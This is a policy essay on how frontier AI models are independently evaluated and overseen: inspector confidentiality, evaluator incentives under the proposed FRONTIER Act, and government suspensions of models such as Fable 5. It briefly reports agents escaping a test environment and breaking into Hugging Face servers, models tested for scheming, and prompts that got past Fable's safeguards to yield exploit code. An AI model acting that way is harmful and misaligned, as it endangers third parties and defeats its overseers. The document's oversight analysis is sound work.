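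The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has similar rules. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. Under its standard inspection agreement, a country can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, provided the documents stay available for another look. Uranium enrichment plants posed a harder problem, because the design of a centrifuge is a commercial secret and could also help someone build a bomb. In 1983 six countries with the technology agreed to let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, a few times a year. Two hours was long enough for the operator to cover sensitive parts, but too short to hide a change in the pipework that would let the plant make uranium for weapons.

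Governments lent most of the inspectors who searched Iraq for illegal weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. That December, the Security Council replaced the inspection body with one whose inspectors were United Nations employees. This history is a strong argument against staffing an AI testing body with engineers on loan from labs, since engineers who expect to return to their employers still have reason to serve them.

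Countries have also used such protections to limit inspections. The IAEA's agreements allow a country to refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced ones working there. The US Senate approved the chemical treaty on the condition that samples collected in the United States never leave the country for analysis. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect companies' confidential information, and the treaty was left without inspectors. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so the rules on managed access have been tested in practice runs but not in a real dispute.

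The comparison with AI fails where a model's danger and its commercial value come from the same ability. A chemical inspector can look for a banned substance and ignore the product, but an evaluator who measures how dangerous a model would be in a cyberattack also measures how well it can find bugs for paying customers. An AI evaluator may also get a job offer from a lab in the middle of a test, whereas a chemical inspector works for an international organization with nothing to sell.

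### Safeguards for testing AI

On-site review keeps the most sensitive material in the developer's building, so a break-in at the evaluator's office can't expose it. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI on devices OpenAI supplies. But a developer can record everything that happens on its own machines, including which files an evaluator opened and which tests looked promising. An independent party should control those logs.

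A secure test environment could keep the developer's model secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator's test questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them. Both would load their material into a sealed computer system that neither controls, and only the scores would come out. This works for a test with a numerical result, but not for finding out why a model deceived somebody, because the evaluator then has to read what the model wrote.

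Split knowledge means giving each person only part of the information. A testing body could send a model under a code name to separate biology, cybersecurity and deception teams, and tell only a scheduling officer the release date. Staff may still recognise a model by its style, and somebody has to combine the results to assess the model overall. But a leak is less likely and easier to trace if three people know the date instead of forty.

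Recusal keeps evaluators from assessing companies they have recently worked for, advised or invested in, and it should begin as soon as they discuss a job with a company. A cooling-off period keeps them from joining a tested company's competitor until what they learned is out of date. Knowing a release date is no longer useful once the model is out, but knowing a training method may stay useful for a year or more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A law should set the length of the period so that evaluators don't have to negotiate a different one with each lab.

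Evaluators have few other places to work, so the testing body would probably have to pay departing staff while they wait to start a new job. At $1 million a year, Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, six months' paid leave would cost $500,000. Ten departures a year would cost $5 million, a small fraction of what a single leak could be worth to a competitor in the example above.

Penalties for leaks are uneven. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. An employee of a private evaluator faces up to ten years for stealing a trade secret, but only if prosecutors can prove that the employee meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would hurt the owner. Careless disclosure doesn't meet that test, although the owner could sue. The July FRONTIER Act would fine a developer for denying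 an IVO access, but it has no fine for an IVO that leaks. Officials could revoke the IVO's licence, but they would be reluctant to if only three IVOs had licences, and revocation wouldn't punish an employee who had already left for a rival lab. Fining the person who leaked the information, and any company that knowingly used it, would be a better deterrent.

### When secrecy protects the developer

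Most of these safeguards also give a developer some control over what an evaluator sees. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, for one release at a time. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may therefore wonder whether it will get to test the next model.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public version. METR probably couldn't have seen the models on any other terms, but readers of the public report can't tell whether a company held back a trade secret or an inconvenient fact.

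The FRONTIER Act would replace the developer's discretion with a legal right of access. The U.S. House of Representatives text treats its two kinds of evaluator differently, though:

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All information reasonably necessary for the audit | All information reasonably necessary for assessment and monitoring |
| Limits the developer may set | Security protocols, including bans on taking notes or copying, on-premises review and confidentiality | "Reasonable" protocols and secrecy terms, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and business information |
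| Duty to report those limits | None stated, though the report must describe the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limit |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The IVO's terms are much better than the compliance auditor's. A developer can't soften a report that officials already have, and an IVO that was refused access has to say so. A compliance auditor could spend a month reading records on the developer's premises and leave without any notes to support its conclusions. The bill is also inconsistent about how much of the audit report officials would see. Under one clause they get a redacted copy, but under another the developer must send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should give officials the full report and apply the IVO's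 terms to auditors.

Developers could also redact the public versions of both reports to protect trade secrets, security and "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things. Redacting details of a safeguard is reasonable while it has a hole that attackers could use. But redaction could also hide that a safeguard never worked, and the bill sets no date on which a redaction expires. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction in an IVO's report, but the public couldn't. No one could get the IVO's report under the Freedom of Information Act either, because the bill exempts it. The exemption stops competitors from using that law to obtain a developer's secrets, but it also shuts out journalists and researchers.

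A right to see documents is of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

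ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him he was fired for how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

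Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. An employee can break a genuine rule on sensitive information by giving an investigator what they need. But OpenAI had hired the investigator, written the rules on what its staff could share, and decided who had broken them. Whatever the researchers did, their former colleagues now have reason to be cautious with evaluators.

Five weeks later OpenAI announced its programme of on-site assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that promise (NPR: *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides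 whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, which may include the most capable ones.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of findings that Apollo can't establish independently. However, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits on its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can likewise report what OpenAI refused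 it, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are real concessions, since no law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in. But the unredacted findings still stay with people responsible for OpenAI, and no regulator is entitled to them.

A developer has good reasons to keep its methods from competitors and unfixed flaws from attackers, but those reasons don't justify keeping either from the regulator. Securities law already makes this distinction, since the Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to it. A frontier AI law could void any secrecy term that stops an evaluator or employee from speaking to the regulator, while keeping the ban on telling rivals. The July FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety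 incidents, but unlike California's SB 53, it has no clause against firing employees who speak up.

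## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Most proposals for private evaluation follow financial auditing, in which the company under review hires and pays the reviewer. The evaluator's next contract then depends on the company it is judging. A legal right to speak to the regulator won't help much if the evaluator expects to lose its biggest client for using that right.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a model and has to decide whether to report it. It gains by keeping quiet if

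V > q × P

where V is the future profit it would lose by reporting the flaw, q is the chance that somebody discovers the omission, and P is what discovery would cost it. Say the evaluator expects to earn $12 million from this client over the next few years and would lose all of it by being honest. There is a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost it $100 million in lost clients, lawsuits and the loss of its licence. The expected penalty is only $5 million, so silence is worth $7 million.

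| Change to the rules | V | q | P | q × P | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Frequent repeat tests by someone else | $12 million | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | No |
| An extra fine of $200 million | $12 million | 5% | $300 million | $15 million | No |
| A public office assigns and pays the evaluator | None | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | No |
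| Immunity from lawsuits worth $40 million | $12 million | 5% | $60 million | $3 million | Yes |

The large fine has limited deterrent value because an evaluator can't lose more than it owns. If the whole organisation is worth $50 million, a $300 million penalty deters it no more than a $50 million one. Repeat tests and outside assignment don't have this weakness, but under outside assignment a developer can still offer a friendly evaluator a job or a consulting contract.

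Many evaluators would report a flaw whatever the consequences for them, but even an honest evaluator can be lenient without noticing. Research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, the threat of a fine may change little, and who the evaluator thinks of as its client matters more.

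### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these reforms comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit annual environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The system had formal safeguards. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

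*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards failed. Plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

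With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

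The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

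The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The improvement can't have come from better firms joining, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where they had been assigned, paid centrally and re-checked. But some cheating continued. Under the new system, 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

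More honest reports also led plants to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely in water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The reductions came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants had the most reason to cut back. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over. AI developers would probably also respond to honest audits where officials were likely to act on them, so a regulator that never acted on a critical report would waste much of the benefit of an independent evaluator.

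The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and report no more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with re-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they would still have a reason to skip measurements. There is some weaker evidence about accuracy pay, which began a year after the other changes. When it began, auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution while reports under the old system stayed flat, but something else could have changed at the same time.

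Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warned that results might fade after two years if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. At the time, they knew of no market that had adopted a similar reform. India's 2025 national audit rules provide for random assignment, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says their success will depend partly on the auditors' capacity and independence.

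### Credit ratings, carbon credits and Boeing

Conflicts of this kind also arise outside poorly funded regulators, including at credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

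Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues connect biased ratings to commercial interest. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the customers. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the formula predicts when V rises.

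In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge for their work upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to collect several opinions and pay only for the one it liked, but the issuer could still choose the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to certain securities, as the Gujarat researchers were doing with auditors. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never introduced the system.

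AI evaluation may have more in common with the auditing of carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their emissions. An auditor has to estimate what a project's emissions would have been without the credits, and nobody can measure that. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes a study of American projects that capture methane from livestock manure. The projects' developers chose and paid the auditors, who approved credits based on inflated assumptions about what emissions would have been without them. An AI evaluator weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks could just as easily accept a client's optimistic estimate.

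The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets selected employees of a manufacturer certify on its behalf that parts of the manufacturer's aircraft meet safety rules. Boeing pays and promotes the engineers who do this for its aircraft, so for them V could be a whole career. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee published results from an internal Boeing survey in which many of these engineers reported undue pressure.

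Delegating certification work to Boeing's engineers wasn't the only cause of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved, and they might have done so even if government inspectors had done all the certification work. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers Boeing selects, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with their work. But Boeing still pays them, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the work itself. An AI regulator short of staff would likewise be tempted to let a lab's safety team certify the lab's models.

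### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's main evaluators would come from outside the company being evaluated. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation that wants to become an IVO would have to give the Commerce Department a plan covering its tests, staff qualifications, any subcontractors and how it will keep up with the technology. The department could license the applicant only if it found every part of the plan adequate.

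A very large developer must then "retain" a licensed IVO, and nothing in the bill stops it from picking whichever one it prefers. King expects this freedom to improve the service, because no developer will want an IVO that is slow, incompetent or more expensive than the others. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, also wants a competitive market of verifiers. They are probably right about speed and price, but a developer has just as much reason to avoid an IVO known for finding problems. Gujarat's auditors also competed on price, partly by not taking measurements.

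Several rules would limit the damage. At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell both within seven days. But a developer could still argue its case while the IVO was writing a report.

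The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks, but the bill sets no minimum frequency, so a busy or friendly department might never order one. The bill also doesn't require a different IVO to do the work, and having the first IVO repeat its own assessment would hardly raise the chance of discovering an omission.

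An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. The rule is well designed because it gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing.

The other penalties are weak. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion to a cyberattack by the model therefore couldn't sue the IVO, even if it had lied about the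 danger. Some immunity is sensible, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator and few would enter the market without protection. Congress could protect evaluators that make honest mistakes and still allow lawsuits and fines for deliberate lies.

The bill has stricter independence rules for the yearly compliance audit than for the IVOs' evaluation, which matters more because it judges whether the framework is good enough. For the audit, the statute bans pay that depends on the result and financial ties between the auditor and the developer. It contains neither ban for IVOs. The Commerce Department could include both in its conflict-of-interest rules, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources, but developers could lobby against them after most of the public had stopped paying attention. The bill also sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract, so a developer could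 apparently replace its IVO after a critical report. Congress should put both bans and a minimum contract length in the statute.

| | Gujarat trial | IVOs under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer, by implication |
| The fee | Flat, and high enough to cover honest work | Left to the contract, unless the department regulates it |
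| Re-checks | A random 20% of readings, by a different body | Whenever the department orders one |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None, but a missed failure can cost the licence |

Congress couldn't copy the Gujarat system exactly. The trial drew on dozens of audit firms, but there might be only about half a dozen very large AI developers and as many potential IVOs. An AI evaluator also needs months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, so a public office could assign an IVO to each developer for three years, without renewal, choosing only from IVOs with no ties to any frontier developer. Being lenient would then not help an IVO keep its contract.

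Re-checks would be harder to adapt to AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a lab may have changed its model by then, and two honest IVOs might disagree about whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks. It would be fairer to repeat the measurable parts of an assessment, such as how often the model helped with a banned request, than to penalise an IVO because another reached a different verdict. The re-checker would also need the same version of the model, but the bill doesn't clearly require developers and IVOs to keep it, although they must keep reports and supporting materials for five years. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) similarly warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

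### Regulatory markets and vigilant evaluators

The idea behind IVOs is older than the bill. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop a proposal they first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy the services they describe. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards leave decisions about public values to people whom voters can't remove. They propose that the government decide what regulation must achieve and that licensed private regulators compete over how to achieve it.

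For example, a government might require a reasonably low rate of accidents from self-driving cars. Private regulators could write their own requirements, monitor the manufacturers and penalise violations. This would give them more power than an IVO, which can only recommend changes and refer violations to officials. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will also produce new technology, such as AI tools that continuously sample a bank's transactions. A private regulator could get licences in several countries and adjust its service to each one's goals. Each government would audit the regulators it had licensed to check that they were achieving the outcomes it had set.

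That last step works much better for cars than for catastrophic risk. A lenient regulator of self-driving cars would soon have a worse accident record than a strict one. But a lenient IVO and a strict IVO might both go ten years without a catastrophe, and officials who looked only at outcomes couldn't tell them apart. The government would have to test some of the models itself or pay someone else to.

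*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should reward private regulators in such a market. In its main example, an evaluator can spend one unit of money on good tests, which catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Without them, it never catches anyone. Developers see how good the evaluator is and then decide whether to work safely. The government has 1.2 units per developer to spend on rewards.

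One option is to pay evaluators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Bova and colleagues show that this fails when developers behave safely only under a good evaluator. A good evaluator then has nobody to catch and loses what it spent on testing, while a careless one spends nothing and breaks even. Evaluators therefore stop paying for good tests, and developers go back to behaving unsafely.

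Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every evaluator but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe developer. The good evaluator now earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units, and the careless one ends up with nothing. In general, the payment *g* has to satisfy

g > c ÷ (1 − p²)

where *c* is the extra cost of good tests and *p* is the chance that a poor evaluator catches an unsafe developer anyway. If *p* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the cost of the tests. If *p* is 50%, it has to be a third higher. Too generous a payment causes trouble as well, because evaluators will then slow developers down even where the risk is low. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences has a similar logic to the vigilant incentive, with the licence taking the place of the payment.

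The result depends heavily on the government finding out which unsafe developers an evaluator missed. If it discovered only half of them, a careless evaluator would keep its 1.2 units half the time and earn 0.6 on average, three times as much as a good evaluator. With these numbers, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses for good evaluators to earn more than careless ones. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a government capable of monitoring the market.

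The model also leaves out the problem in Gujarat, because its developers can't reward leniency with another contract. It matches them with evaluators and fixes what an evaluator earns from its clients. It also assumes 50 evaluators and 50 developers that gradually copy their more successful peers, whereas a handful of frontier labs would plan ahead. The model is therefore a good argument for paying evaluators when they find nothing wrong, but not for letting developers choose them.

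### If there are too few evaluators

Even an honest evaluator could favour incumbents by serving them first. A leading lab offers more money than a newcomer, its contract will probably continue for years, and the evaluator already knows its systems. Incumbents are also booking evaluators before any federal law requires it, through the White House accord and OpenAI's on-site assessments. There is no evidence that a newcomer has had to wait as a result, but evaluation is not yet compulsory, so none would need to.

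Under the July bill, once the system has been running for a year, a company that becomes a very large developer would have 90 days to retain an IVO, whether or not one is available. If the company needed six months to find one, it could face up to about $90 million in fines at $1 million a day. A company with over $5 billion in revenue could survive that. The fines are a greater danger to developers one tier down, which would have the same 90 days to hire a compliance auditor with expertise in frontier safety. A developer that had earned $60 million in revenue over three years could owe more than that in fines. Under a law that required approval before release, such as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a shortage of outside evaluators could keep a newcomer's model off the market.

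The bill does order the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to new ones. Those reports would alert Congress to a shortage, but they wouldn't fix it. Having more IVOs would help newcomers, but it would also give an incumbent a better chance of finding a lenient one as long as developers choose their own. If someone other than the developer assigned the IVO, Congress could encourage new evaluators without that drawback.

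A public office that assigned evaluators could also give newcomers a place in the queue, if IVOs had to accept the office's assignments or give up their licences. But assigning evaluators wouldn't add staff. If three IVOs could each handle two labs, a seventh lab would still have to wait.

Pooled fees would remove an evaluator's financial reason to prefer a large client. Suppose seven developers each need an assessment costing $20 million a year. They could pay the total of $140 million into a fund in proportion to their spending on AI, and the fund would pay the same fee for each assessment. A newcomer responsible for 2% of the spending would contribute $2.8 million. The developers would still want a low total, so the law should base the fee on what a thorough assessment costs. If the fee is too low, evaluators may skip measurements, as the Gujarat auditors often did.

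A reserved-capacity rule could address the shortage directly by requiring each IVO to keep, for example, 15% of its staff time free for newcomers. For an IVO with 40 specialists who cost $1 million each, that would be $6 million a year, which the fund could cover. When no newcomer needed an assessment, the reserved staff could re-check other IVOs' work. Conflicts of interest might still rule out the only IVO with time available, in which case CAISI could do the assessment if Congress gave it the staff. According to King, an earlier draft of the bill gave CAISI a place in the IVO system and $100 million a year, which would pay for five assessments at $20 million each.

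While these arrangements are being built, Congress could stop the fines from accruing against a developer that has applied on time and is still waiting for an evaluator. The exception should apply only if the developer accepts the first qualified evaluator available, so that it can't be used to avoid scrutiny.

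## Powers to block or suspend a model

Evaluators can identify a dangerous model, but only an official with the power to halt it can keep it off the market. That power is much more valuable to a competitor than the power to impose fines, because a halt sends customers to companies that can still sell their models, while a fine goes to the Treasury.

Suppose a developer's new model is three months ahead of a competitor's. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional suspension of up to 45 days and then a final one of 90. The provisional suspension alone could use up half the lead, and the two together could put the developer 45 days behind. In the meantime, businesses would sign contracts with other suppliers and build products around those suppliers' models. The competitor might have put only a few weeks of two researchers' time into the complaint that prompted the suspension, and it would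 gain even if officials later decided the model was safe.

Officials can't solve this by ignoring tips from competitors, because rival labs employ many of the people who are best at finding flaws in a model, and a self-interested tip can still be true.

### From a tip to an order

A competitor could misuse the process at every step between its first complaint and the day the model returns.

| Step | How a competitor could misuse it | Possible safeguard |
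|---|---|---|
| Tip | It reports a flaw that its own model shares | It must run the same test on its own model and disclose its commercial interest |
| First contact | Its chief executive phones a cabinet secretary, while a startup fills in a form | One office receives all complaints and logs every contact |
| Investigation | Officials short of time rely on its account, or on an evaluator with ties to it | Government staff or an independent evaluator reproduce the flaw |
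| Judging severity | It helped to write the scale | Officials publish the scale in advance and compare the model with others on sale |
| Order | It presses for a full halt when a limit on one use would be enough | Officials must choose the narrowest order that removes the danger |
| Lifting the order | It reports a new flaw each time the developer fixes the last one | The order states what the developer must do to end it |

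### Drug makers' petitions against generics

Brand-name drug makers have used complaints this way for decades. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" with the FDA, for example to ask for more tests before the agency approves a generic copy of a drug. If a drug earns $100 million a month and a petition costs $500,000, the petition is worth filing even with a 1% chance of delaying the generic by a month.

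*Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (2012), by Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander, found that the FDA denied about four in five of the petitions that brand-name companies filed from 2001 to 2010. A denied petition isn't necessarily dishonest, but it could still benefit the company, because the FDA sometimes delayed approving the generic drug while it considered the arguments.

In 2006 ViroPharma, which sold the antibiotic Vancocin, began a six-year challenge to the method the FDA planned to use to judge generic versions. The Federal Trade Commission later counted 43 submissions to the FDA and three lawsuits. In April 2012 the FDA rejected ViroPharma's petition and approved generics on the same day. The commission sued the company in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier and the commission hadn't shown that the company was about to repeat it.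 No court decided whether the petitions had been an abuse.

Antitrust law is a weak deterrent even when a case comes in time. The Noerr doctrine, which protects joint lobbying, also protects complaints to an agency unless they are a sham. A complaint is a sham only if it is objectively baseless and the company meant to hurt its competitor through the process itself. The doctrine would probably protect a lab that reported a real but trivial flaw in a competitor's model.

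In 2007, Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress also gave the agency 180 days to answer a petition, then cut that to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned the facts they rely on and name anyone who paid them to file. The FDA can also reject a petition immediately if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face.

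The reform seems to have reduced delays more than it reduced petitions. The FDA has since reported only a few approvals delayed by petitions. But Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA denied 92% of petitions from 2011 to 2015 under the new rules, and that companies had filed nearly 40% within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring. The rules on delay and disclosure would suit AI well, but the 150-day limit is too long because a frontier model may be out of date by then.

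### How Fable 5 went offline

The first US order to stop a commercial AI model followed a complaint from a company that both invested in the developer and competed with it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

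Amazon's researchers then found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials before the shutdown, according to Axios.

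According to Anthropic's side, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

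The legal basis was export control law, under which giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. The order might also conflict with court decisions that treat published code as protected speech.

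The two sides give different accounts of the reasons. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said that a trusted partner had found the flaw, that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

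Anthropic had an interest in that result, but two security experts who reviewed evidence from Amazon's research also doubted the case for the order. Katie Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos of Stanford found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If they are right, the government halted one company's product for a weakness that its competitors' products shared.

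Amazon's call may not have been the main cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. This was a more serious concern than the reported flaw, but it was about Mythos, so it gave less reason to withdraw Fable.

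The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and a significant amount of compute.

### OpenAI's Sol

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that on June 26 OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers at the administration's request. The government never formally ordered the restriction. OpenAI submitted names and the government responded. The company called the arrangement voluntary but didn't want it to become the long-term default. The voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered on June 2 wasn't ready yet.

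About 20 customers had access at first. CAISI tested Sol, and Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI made "significant changes" at the government's request, but the reports don't describe them. Public release began on July 9. Altman called the process collaborative, but OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after Anthropic lost its best model. One person told Axios after the Fable order that companies "will not screw with the White House".

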